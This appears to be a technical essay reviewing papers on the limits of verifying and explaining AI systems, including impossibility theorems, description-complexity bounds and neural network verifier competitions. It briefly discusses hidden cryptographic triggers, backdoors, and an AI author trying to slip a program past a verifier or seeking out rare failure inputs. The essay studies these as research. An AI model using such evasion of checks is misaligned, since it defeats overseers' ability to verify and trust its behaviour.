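Two recent papers use the same mathematics to argue that general AI conflicts with guaranteed safety. Their conclusions depend on how they define "safe" and "general".

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". Trust is the assumption that the system is safe. A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The version for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, is titled *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* and renames safety "accuracy" and AGI "human-level reasoning". The new names are less likely to mislead, since a system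 that never makes a false claim may still do harm.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A checks whether programs always halt. A program G runs A on G's own code. G runs forever if A outputs "always halts" and stops at once if A outputs anything else. An accurate A therefore cannot output "always halts", so G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this, but A itself has to output "don't know".

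The human can prove what A cannot only by assuming that A is accurate. One could build a new system that also assumes A's accuracy and can handle G, but another program, built around the new system, would defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this and say they are not arguing that humans reason better in general. They also describe the result as a worst case, so a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and they allow that looser definitions of accuracy and trust might be compatible with human-level reasoning. The result means that a sound verifier must leave some good programs uncertified. The 2026 version extends this from halting to other properties of behaviour, including whether a program ever enters a state listed as harmful.

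*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. It defines an alignment property as any set of functions that count as acceptable behaviour, and a universal verifier as one that decides, for every program, whether it computes a function in that set. Under these definitions, Rice's theorem directly implies that no universal verifier exists.

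Gumbau Mezquita answers the objection that real hardware is finite with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It shows that no program can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. This rules out a general method for certifying safety on all possible finite machines at once, but Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can in principle certify it on one particular machine.

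The paper's other main theorem is about self-modification. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a modification keeps a safe program safe or an unsafe one unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the verifier knows that the current one is. As with Hasan's corollary, this does not follow. In the paper's own example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the modified program runs forever on every input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and a verifier can always correctly answer "no". Deciding whether the modification changes the program's status is hard here only because it requires finding out whether the current version is safe, which the verifier already knows.

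The conclusion is true for some other modifications. Call a program safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and suppose its next version does so only if the old version halts on input 1. Knowing that the old version is safe then doesn't help a verifier determine whether the new one is. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a developer may be able to avoid the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of modifications, and that the result does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

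### Verifiers for particular kinds of system

The standard reply to these results is that nobody needs a verifier that works for every program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that verifying alignment is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. The paper argues that alignment is not solvable in general, but accepts that such proofs do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

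Melo and colleagues emphasize the word "arbitrary". A developer can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems known to have the property. Suppose the rule is that an output must lie between 0 and 1. If the last step replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, the rule holds whatever the weights are, so the verifier does not have to examine them.

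Melo and colleagues extend the idea to any rule that a program can check on a single input and output. The system computes its output and a judge program tests it. If the output fails, the system returns a default answer known to be acceptable. For the screening program, the judge would count the yes answers, and the system would change any approval with fewer than 12 to a refusal. This requires a model that always halts and a judge that correctly encodes what people want. Melo and colleagues consider writing such a judge the main practical difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee may fail if the model runs in an agent loop, unless the loop also has a step limit.

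How limiting a special-purpose verifier is depends on which programs it rejects. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the problems came from programs built to defeat the checker and were not typical of the rest. That is reassuring if the developer is honest, but less so if the system's author, human or AI, wants to get something past the verifier. A sound verifier is safe even then, because it can reject any program it cannot certify. But an honest developer may have to rewrite a harmless program in a form the verifier can handle. For the screening program, this could mean removing every loop that has no fixed limit. The verifier could then run the program on all 1,048,576 sheets, and each run would be guaranteed to end.

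## How short can a description be before it must be wrong?

Leaving the odd sheet out of the twelve-yes rule saves 20 bits and causes one error in 1,048,576. For some systems, shortening the description by the same amount causes more errors. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) presents theorems on this trade-off between length and accuracy, and concludes that some regulations require the mathematically impossible. Several of the theorems are false or weaker than they look. Work on data compression and approximation contains correct versions of most of them, and these rule out fewer descriptions that are both short and accurate.

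### The complexity gap theorem

Rao measures the complexity of a system f by K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. According to the "complexity gap theorem", a description g must differ from f on at least one input if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant.

The theorem follows directly from the definition of K. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The argument doesn't need the constant. The theorem doesn't show how often f and g differ.

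A large gap doesn't imply many errors either. Suppose the screening program refuses 9,949 passing sheets with no pattern. An exact description then takes about 61,500 bits, of which 61,100 identify the refused sheets. Without that list, the description is only about 400 bits long but still correct for more than 99 percent of the sheets.

Rao also shows that, in the worst case, a description that is too short must be off by at least the smallest distance between a correct output and any other possible output. If the outputs are "approve" and "refuse", and a wrong answer counts as a distance of 1, this minimum is 1. The twelve-yes rule and a rule that gets every sheet wrong both have a worst-case error of 1. If the outputs are real numbers, a wrong output can be as close to the right one as we like, so the minimum is zero. The minimum doesn't rise in either case as the description gets shorter.

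### How much length can errors save?

We can get a more useful bound by counting corrections. Let x be a system's full table of yes/no outputs, with N entries, and let y be the table that a description produces, with a share δ of its entries wrong. Anyone who has y can recover x by flipping the wrong entries. For δ up to one half, there are at most 2^(N·H(δ)) ways to choose which entries to flip, where

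H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)).

The corrections therefore take at most about N·H(δ) bits, which gives

K(y) ≥ K(x) − N·H(δ) − O(log N).

The curve behind this inequality gives the shortest possible description length for each permitted error rate. Vereshchagin and Vitányi study it in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. For the 1,048,576 answer sheets, permitting errors on 1 percent can save at most about 84,700 bits. If a system's table has a complexity of 500,000 bits, a description of it must therefore be at least about 415,000 bits long to be right 99 percent of the time. If the complexity is only 61,500 bits, as with the patternless refusals, the inequality sets no minimum.

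The actual saving can be anything from nothing to this maximum. *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018) gives an example based on error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings so different from one another that a decoder can repair a limited number of errors. If the system's table is chosen at random from a code with 2^(N/2) strings of length N that can repair errors in 1 percent of the entries, its complexity is about N/2, or 524,000 bits for our N. The decoder can turn any table with up to 1 percent of errors back into the original, so the faulty table must be about as complex as the original and tolerating the errors saves nothing.

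Errors shorten a description only if they fall in the right places. The same paper shows that randomly changing a share of the entries in a table of intermediate complexity will, with high probability, make the table more complex, so a wrong description can easily be longer than an exact one. Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin (2026), in *Maximal Kolmogorov Complexity in a Hamming Ball*, work out how complex a table can become after a given number of changes.

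Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, between the extremes, the curve can take almost any shape in which length falls as the permitted error grows, as long as the length never falls faster than the number of bits needed for corrections rises. One of their examples is almost flat between error shares of 1/6 and 1/3. With a table of 1,048,576 entries, the system in this example has a complexity of about 767,000 bits. A description of about 86,000 bits can be right on five sixths of the inputs, but one that is noticeably shorter is wrong on at least about a third.

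Rao offers a theorem against such sudden jumps. For smooth functions, once a description is long enough, each additional bit is supposed to reduce the error by no more than the bit before it. This is true but trivial, because once descriptions are as long as K(f), the smallest possible error is zero and stays zero. The theorem therefore holds from that length onwards whatever happens at shorter lengths, and it does not support Rao's practical advice that extra length soon stops being worthwhile.

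Making a description longer sometimes stops being useful. Vereshchagin and Vitányi report an experiment with a picture of a cross with random noise added, using an ordinary compression method in place of Kolmogorov complexity (K). Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits, but the best description of about 250 bits gave the original clean cross with only three wrong pixels. Longer descriptions reproduced more of the noise.

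### Random functions

A system is hardest to describe briefly when a separate coin flip decided its output for each combination of inputs. Rao claims that for such a system with n yes/no inputs, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), every description of up to about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the 2^n input combinations. For 20 inputs, that would cover almost every description shorter than the full table of outputs.

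A description can be much shorter than the full table of outputs and still be right on most inputs. Suppose the table lists a one-bit output for each of 1,048,576 inputs. We can store the outputs for three quarters of the inputs, which takes 786,432 bits, and give one fixed answer for the rest. If we choose whichever answer is more often correct for those remaining inputs, at most half of these guesses are wrong. The description is then about 262,000 bits shorter than the table and wrong on at most an eighth of all inputs.

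Rao's mistake is in adding up probabilities. The chance that one particular description agrees with the random function on more than three quarters of the inputs is at most e^(−2^n/8), which is about 2^(−0.18·2^n). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions of k bits or less, so the chance that at least one of them does this well is at most

2^(k + 1 − 0.18·2^n).

The bound is tiny as long as k is well below 0.18 times 2^n, which is about 189,000 bits for 20 inputs. For longer descriptions it exceeds 1 and is uninformative, but Rao treats it as tiny for k almost up to 2^n.

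The inequality from Vereshchagin and Vitányi gives nearly exact values, because for a random table the largest possible saving is also achievable. For 20 inputs, the approximate lengths in bits are:

| Share of wrong answers permitted | Storing part of the table and guessing the rest | Shortest possible description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049,000 | 1,049,000 |
| 1 percent | 1,028,000 | 964,000 |
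| 12.5 percent | 786,000 | 479,000 |
| 25 percent | 524,000 | 198,000 |

The shortest descriptions use a list of tables chosen so that every possible table is within the permitted error of one on the list. The description only has to give that table's position in the list. A short program can construct the list, but running it would take far too long.

The part of Rao's theorem that survives is that a random function has no accurate description much shorter than a table of its outputs. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave like random functions in some regions of their input space. They may, but the theorem provides no evidence that they do. A large model's weights are far shorter than a table of its outputs on all possible inputs.

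### Smooth functions

Many systems output a number, such as a risk score, and give similar scores to similar inputs. A function f is *L-Lipschitz* if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, meaning that its output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose there are d inputs, each between 0 and 1, so that together they form a d-dimensional cube.

Rao describes such a function by dividing the cube into a grid with m cells along each side and storing the function's value at the centre of each cell. No point in a cell is further than √d/(2m) from its centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). For L = 1 and an error of 0.1, m must be at least 5√d. In two dimensions this means 8 cells per side, or 64 cells in total. In ten dimensions it means 16 per side, and the total is 16^10, about 10^12. (Rounding the stored values adds a little error, so the grid has to be slightly finer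 in practice.)

This is an upper bound, so a particular function may have a much shorter description. Rao therefore adds a lower bound, claiming that any k-bit description of any L-Lipschitz function has a worst-case error of at least about L/2^(k/d). A constant function disproves this, because it is L-Lipschitz for every L and has a very short exact description. The proof treats the largest change that the Lipschitz condition permits as the change that actually occurs. It also assumes that a description must give the same output throughout each of a limited number of regions, but the function that returns its first input varies as fast as L = 1 permits, and a few words describe it exactly.

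The lower bound would be weak even if it were correct. For ten dimensions and an error of 0.1, it would require only about 33 bits, roughly enough to specify one point of the cube to the same accuracy, while the grid has a trillion cells. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) proves that specifying a smooth function on a space takes exponentially more bits than specifying a point in it.

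The correct lower bound applies to a whole class of functions. Dutta and Nguyen (2018), in *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions*, use a concept due to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, the *ε-entropy* of a class, which they define as the smallest number of bits that can represent any member to accuracy ε. For L-Lipschitz functions of d variables, with d fixed, the number of bits needed for an error of Δ grows in proportion to (L/Δ)^d.

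We can see why by dividing the ten-dimensional cube into 4^10, or 1,048,576, cells. In the middle of each cell, let the function form a cone that rises or falls by 0.125 with a slope of 1, and let it be zero everywhere else. The function is 1-Lipschitz whichever way the cones point, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Any two of them differ by 0.25 at the tip of some cone, so no description can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own description, and nearly all of these descriptions must be about a million bits long because there are too few shorter ones.

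*Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) uses a similar count of bumps and obtains a matching upper bound with a fixed number of bits per grid cell. The exponent d is therefore correct, but according to the paper the constants are far from exact, as the gap between a million and a trillion in this example suggests. The result shows that some smooth functions of many inputs have no short, accurate description, but it doesn't show that a given credit model is one of them.

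Rao is more optimistic about *local* explanations, which describe a system only near one input, and claims that their length barely depends on the number of dimensions. This is true within a distance of Δ/L from the input, where the function changes so little that one number is enough. In a larger neighbourhood, which the cones could also fill, Rao's program looks up the right value for each small region, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store those values.

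A more useful exception applies when the real inputs lie on a surface with few dimensions. In Rao's example, the data have 1,000 dimensions but stay close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. The resulting description may be accurate on ordinary inputs and completely wrong elsewhere, so someone who can submit an unusual input can still find its errors.

### Do the theorems make some regulations impossible?

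Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error at the same time. The proof assumes that a person can understand only up to a certain level of complexity and that the system is far above that level. Rao then claims that the minimum error from the gap theorem exceeds any negligible level once the system is complex enough. But that minimum is the distance between adjacent possible outputs, which doesn't depend on the system's complexity.

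If "negligible" refers to the worst case, one wrong yes/no answer is too many, and even the twelve-yes rule fails. If it refers to the mismatch rate, the proof gives no minimum description length.

The proof also treats capability as if it were complexity. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation fits on a few pages, although it would take far too long to run. A table of a million coin flips is far more complex but has no use.

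If a regulator required every conceivable system to have a description of at most 10,000 bits with a mismatch rate below 1 percent, some systems, including random functions, could not meet the requirement. The rule would therefore restrict which systems developers may deploy. The amount of capability lost would depend on whether useful systems resemble random functions, and the counting arguments cannot settle that.

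Rao also recommends that regulators assess whether a requirement is mathematically feasible before they impose it. They can show that it is feasible by producing a description that meets it. Proving that it is infeasible is much harder. An exact description counts as an approximate one with no errors, so a proof that no description of up to 50,000 bits achieves 1 percent error would also prove that K(f) is above 50,000. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof from the axioms in the earlier example. The assessment is easier if the regulator fixes a format, such as decision trees with at most ten nodes, because then there may be few enough candidates to test.

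Rao reads Article 13 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that users can interpret a high-risk system's output while the system remains accurate, and suggests that these demands may contradict each other. The theorems don't support this, because an imperfect description doesn't make the system less accurate, and a user may be able to interpret an output without a description that fully matches the whole system. Rao's more modest advice is that rules should state both how long an explanation may be and how much error is acceptable for a given purpose. This is sensible and doesn't depend on the impossibility theorem.

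### When good predictions require a long description

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) avoids the weakness of the gap theorem by taking the system's performance into account. It covers systems that assign probabilities to outputs, as language models do. Given an input x, the environment produces an output y, such as the text that actually follows a prompt. If the system gave y the probability Q(y | x), its *log-perplexity* is −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. A probability of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits, and better predictions give lower values.

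They call a description "completely faithful" for the input x if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. If the description takes B bits, they prove that

−log₂ Q(y | x) + B + 2 log₂(B + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output.

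The proof builds a two-part code for y. The first part is the description, from which a program can compute all the probabilities. The program then lists the possible outputs in a fixed order and gives each one a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability. The second part is a binary fraction that falls inside y's segment. This fraction needs about −log₂ Q(y | x) binary digits, or about 10 for a segment of width 1/1,024. A fixed decoder can print y from the two parts, so together they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that prints y. The remaining terms cover the decoder and a marker showing where the description ends.

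Suppose y has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. The description has to supply nearly all of the other 8,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, enough to encode basic English text, that takes about 1,140 characters, ignoring the constant. Ordinary prose carries much less information per character, so a readable description would have to be longer.

A minimum length of about half a page is not a serious obstacle to understanding, but the minimum can grow when one description has to cover many inputs. We can treat 1,000 questions as a single long input and their answers as a single output. If the answers together have a complexity of 100,000 bits and the system's total log-perplexity is 20,000 bits, the description needs about 80,000 bits, or more than 11,000 characters.

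Complex outputs alone don't make the description long. If the environment answers every request with 10,000 new coin flips, y almost certainly has a complexity of about 10,000 bits. No system can predict the flips, so the best it can do is give every sequence the same probability. Its log-perplexity is then also 10,000 bits, so the inequality doesn't force the description to be long, and "all sequences are equally likely" is completely faithful.

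The inequality gives a lower bound on the description's length only if the average complexity of the environment's outputs is well above the environment's entropy, which measures how unpredictable those outputs are. This is because log-perplexity cannot, on average, be lower than entropy. Suzuki and Wang give the example of an environment that always returns the same complex string. Suppose somebody flipped a coin 10,000 times last year and the environment now repeats that sequence on every request. Its entropy is zero, but the complexity of its output is still about 10,000 bits. A system that predicts the sequence with certainty has a log-perplexity of zero, so its description must contain the sequence, which takes more than 1,400 characters.

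The reply shows that the gap can be as large as we like, but it doesn't show that the gap is large for the tasks people give to AI systems. If we replace the system's probabilities with the environment's true probabilities in the same two-part code, we find that the average gap cannot be much larger than the shortest description of those true probabilities. The theorem therefore requires a long description only if the environment has no short description.

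Suzuki and Wang believe that human language has no short faithful description, because nobody produced good text by computer before large models arrived. They call this a hypothesis that numerical computation cannot confirm. It is plausible, since a system that answers questions about history needs many names and dates that no short rule generates. Nobody knows how long the shortest faithful description would be, and the theorem doesn't rule out one the length of a book. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, are a faithful description 56 billion bits long. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person could read about 4 billion bits in a year without sleeping, so reading the weights would take about 14 years.

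Their choice of complexity measure also supports the objection to Rao's gap theorem. They first considered using the complexity of the environment's probability distribution, but proved that this doesn't work. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one output of a simple distribution to another output with an extremely long name makes the distribution very complex, because comparing the new distribution with the old one reveals the long name. But the old distribution still predicts almost perfectly, so a description can be far simpler than what it describes and almost as accurate.

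### Incomplete descriptions

Suzuki and Wang list several limits of their result. It covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave partly faithful ones to future work. It does not account for running time, so a description counts as short even if using it would take longer than the age of the universe. The complexity term cannot be computed, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate how long a particular system's description must be.

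They nevertheless conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incompletely faithful. This conclusion depends on their hypothesis about the environment, and "incompletely faithful" covers a wide range. A description that is wrong about one output in a million is incompletely faithful, and so is one that gives every probability correctly to only six decimal places.

The theorem also constrains incomplete descriptions if we treat the description as a system in its own right. A description that assigns probabilities is completely faithful to those probabilities, so the same inequality applies to it. In the example with a complexity of 10,000 bits, a 100-character description takes 700 bits, so its own log-perplexity must be at least about 9,280 bits, compared with 2,000 for the system. The description therefore cannot predict the full output nearly as well as the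 system does.

Many useful descriptions don't predict the full output. Whether a reply contains a forbidden word is a yes/no question, and a program that prints "no" is short however complex the reply is. The inequality sets no meaningful minimum length for such claims, even if the model has billions of weights.

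## What does it cost to check a description on every input?

If a system has finitely many inputs and always halts, a verifier can decide whether a description fully matches it by running both on every input, but there may be too many inputs for this to be practical. At a million comparisons a second, checking the screening program's 1,048,576 answer sheets takes about one second. With 40 questions the same check takes 13 days, and with 60 it takes more than 36,000 years. With 200 questions there are 2^200 sheets, or about 1.6 × 10^60, and a computer a trillion times faster would still need about 5 × 10^34 years.

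According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that can only run the system, without seeing how it works, may need a number of tests proportional to the number of possible inputs in the worst case. If it skips a single input, the system might be wrong on that input, and the other tests would not reveal the error. For a chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. To check a full match with less work, a verifier therefore has to use the system's code or weights.

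### Agreement and disagreement

Reading the code often helps, but probably not always. Suppose the system and the description are both logic circuits, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. A verifier can join them into one circuit that feeds the same input to both and outputs 1 exactly when their answers differ. The two match on every input if and only if the combined circuit never outputs 1.

When a description and a system are both written as circuits and they don't match, any input on which they differ is a short proof of the mismatch. For a system with 200 yes/no inputs, that proof is 200 bits long, and anyone can check it by running each circuit once. If they do match, trying all 2^200 inputs would prove it, but nobody knows of a short proof that works in general.

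Complexity theory has names for this asymmetry. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. Deciding whether two circuits always agree is in coNP, because an input on which they differ certifies a "no".

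The problem is also coNP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP. The proof uses satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. To find out whether a formula is satisfiable, we can turn it into a circuit and compare that with a circuit that always outputs 0. The two circuits agree on every input exactly when no combination of values satisfies the formula. Most researchers believe no fast method exists and some true statements of agreement have no short certificate, but neither belief has been proved.

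These results describe the hardest cases, and a particular pair of programs may be easy to compare. Suppose the screening program has 200 questions, and its code shows that it uses only the number of yes answers. If the description also depends only on that number, the verifier needs just 201 tests, one for each possible count.

### Neural networks and the circuits inside them

For neural networks, researchers usually pose the problem in the form given by *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). There is a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, and the verifier has to show that

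Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

Checking a description fits this form. If the description is itself a network, we can subtract its output from that of the network it describes and call any large difference unsafe. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard for networks of *ReLU* units, a common type that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to make it hard, because such a network can encode a logical formula. Take the condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A single unit can compute

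max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit for each condition, the network can add up the failures, and asking whether the total can be zero is asking whether the formula is satisfiable. Additional units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so that the verifier can exclude them.

An annual contest between verification programs uses networks of this kind as a test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 of them, which encode formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half the formulas are satisfiable and half aren't. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can catch verifiers that give wrong ones.

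The same encoding shows that it is hard to check the kind of circuit that interpretability researchers extract from a network. We can take a small network and attach a large group of units that changes the output whenever the input satisfies some formula. The small network is then a circuit inside the combined network, and the two give the same output on every yes/no input if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking the circuit is therefore as hard as comparing two logic circuits.

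Finding a circuit also requires searching through subsets of the network's units. A network with 1,000 units has 2^1000 possible subsets, and in the worst case each needs its own check over all inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found many versions of this search intractable. As with logic circuits, a particular network may be much easier to search.

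### Broader claims about safety

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues from such results that no one can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. One of its theorems is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, even if the verifier tolerates some errors. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

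This is correct for perfect safety, but the tolerance adds nothing. For a system with m yes/no inputs, the theorem covers only error rates below 2^(−m). Failing on a single combination of inputs already gives a rate of 2^(−m), so any lower rate means no errors.

Yao also argues that high-stakes systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion. The theorem covers this tolerance only for systems with at most 29 inputs, because 2^(−m) shrinks as the system grows and is below one in a billion from 30 inputs upwards. This contradicts Yao's claim that the tolerance falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. For the systems the theorem does cover, a computer can try every combination of inputs, of which there are at most 537 million. For larger systems, it can still be hard to decide whether the error rate is above or below this limit, but random tests can distinguish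 a rate well below it from one well above it.

In another theorem, on hidden triggers, Yao describes a system that uses a secret key to compute a pseudorandom bit from each input and causes a catastrophe whenever the bit is 1. Yao claims that a verifier would have to break the cryptography to discover this. But the bit is 1 for about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would have about a 99.9 percent chance of revealing the problem. The system would be hard to test only if the trigger were as rare as the odd sheet in the screening example.

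Yao also claims, wrongly, that the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, so that training will almost never find one. A screening network that refuses every applicant by a wide margin obeys the rule against approving anyone with fewer than 12 yes answers. It still obeys the rule after any sufficiently small change to its weights, so the safe settings have positive volume. The proof mistakenly assumes that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe.

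Yao defends worst-case analysis by pointing out that a capable system may seek out the rare inputs on which it fails. This is a good reason to care about every input. But coNP-completeness concerns the systems that are hardest to verify, and developers may be able to build systems that are easier to verify.

In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) studies the different problem of whether a set of written principles has a consistent reading. In Young's example, an AI has to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each term has two possible meanings. "Helpful", for instance, could mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. Some combinations conflict. If "helpful" means doing what users ask, "privacy" cannot mean a ban on recording conversations. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both of the example's constraints. With n ambiguous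 terms there are 2^n combinations, and Young proves that deciding whether any of them is consistent is NP-complete. The proof translates each variable of a logical formula into an ambiguous term.

The theorem is correct, but it does not address whether a system behaves as described, a distinction Young also draws. The verifier is also in a better position here than with a full match, because a "yes" answer has a short certificate. A developer who knows a consistent reading can write it down, and anyone can check it against the constraints.

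An AI can check a short list of principles completely and still answer quickly, since a computer can try eight combinations almost instantly. A developer could also decide how to interpret the principles once, before anyone uses the system. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) concludes that a quick answer rules out a complete check, but that doesn't follow for a short list. Young adds that every specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must leave something out, and proposes physical safety limits that hold whatever the software does. Those omissions are a problem with writing a good description, which is a separate task from checking a system against a description that is already fixed.

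### How exact verifiers work

Programs that verify neural networks calculate what a network can output across a whole region of inputs, instead of trying the inputs one at a time. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method finds the range of each unit, layer by layer. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for the fact that a and b depend on the same x and cannot both be large.

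The verifier can now split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and the output is at most 1. Together the cases cover every input, so they prove the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1. If a case had failed, the verifier would have split it further or searched it for a counterexample.

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and once a case fixes every unit's state, the network is a linear formula. The method therefore always reaches an answer eventually. But 300 undecided units can produce up to 2^300 cases, so the verifier needs bounds tight enough to settle most of them without splitting.

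The verifier can get better bounds by tracking how the units relate to each other. On this range, a is never more than (1 + x)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two formulas cancels x and shows that the output is at most 1, without any splitting. A *zonotope* also preserves such relations. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as a centre point and a list of directions, where one can move any amount between −1 and 1 steps along each direction. If two units depend on the same direction, the verifier can account for the fact that they move together.

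For large networks, verifiers usually stop before they have examined every case. They remain sound, but they may return "unknown".

### What verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year's contest, which had 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN, a program that combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors, won. It won again in 2026 against twelve other programs, on 30 sets of problems. In the main part of that contest, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

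The problems vary greatly in what they ask. These are some of the 2026 results:

| Network | Number of weights | Claim to check | Solved by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions in every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
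| Picture generators | 500,000 to 68 million | The picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance, for small ranges of five inputs | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same label after tiny changes to one image | 160 of 200 |

The aircraft problems show how much the methods have improved. Originally, some took seconds, some took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

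The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. The claims about it concern small changes to particular images, and some allow only a single pixel to change. If an image consists of 3,072 numbers and each may move one brightness level up or down, a claim about that one image covers about 10^1465 versions of it, far too many to try. But there are about 10^7398 possible images of that size, so the claim covers almost none of them. Of the networks in the table, only the controllers have claims that cover every input within the system's limits, and these networks take two to six numbers as input and have at most a few thousand weights.

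One set of problems closely resembles checking a short description. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway and has about 203,000 weights and four inputs. The description divides the inputs into regions and gives a linear formula for each, and the verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula. In 2026 the contest also adopted a new file format that can express claims about several networks at once, which is useful when both the system and its description are networks.

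Transformers are harder to verify. One set of problems uses image-classifying transformers, which its designers deliberately limited to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. Some of the picture generators also contain transformers, but the claims about them involve only five inputs. Problems about text use a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, but the verifier checks only a classifier of about 4,000 weights that takes those numbers as input, so a proof doesn't cover the language model.

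Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but some inputs still take too long to check. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained for this purpose. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. On one task, the failure rate was 6.6 percent for the standard network and 14.3 percent for a wider version.

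Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-place program gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although an AI model wrote most of it in two months. The organisers want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

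Rounding causes another problem. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each calculation, and different machines may round differently. If an output lies very close to the limit, a claim that holds in exact arithmetic may be false when the network runs.

### Compact proofs

The 200-question example needed only 201 tests because the verifier knew that the program just counts the yes answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) first showed that understanding a trained transformer can shorten a proof about it in a similar way.

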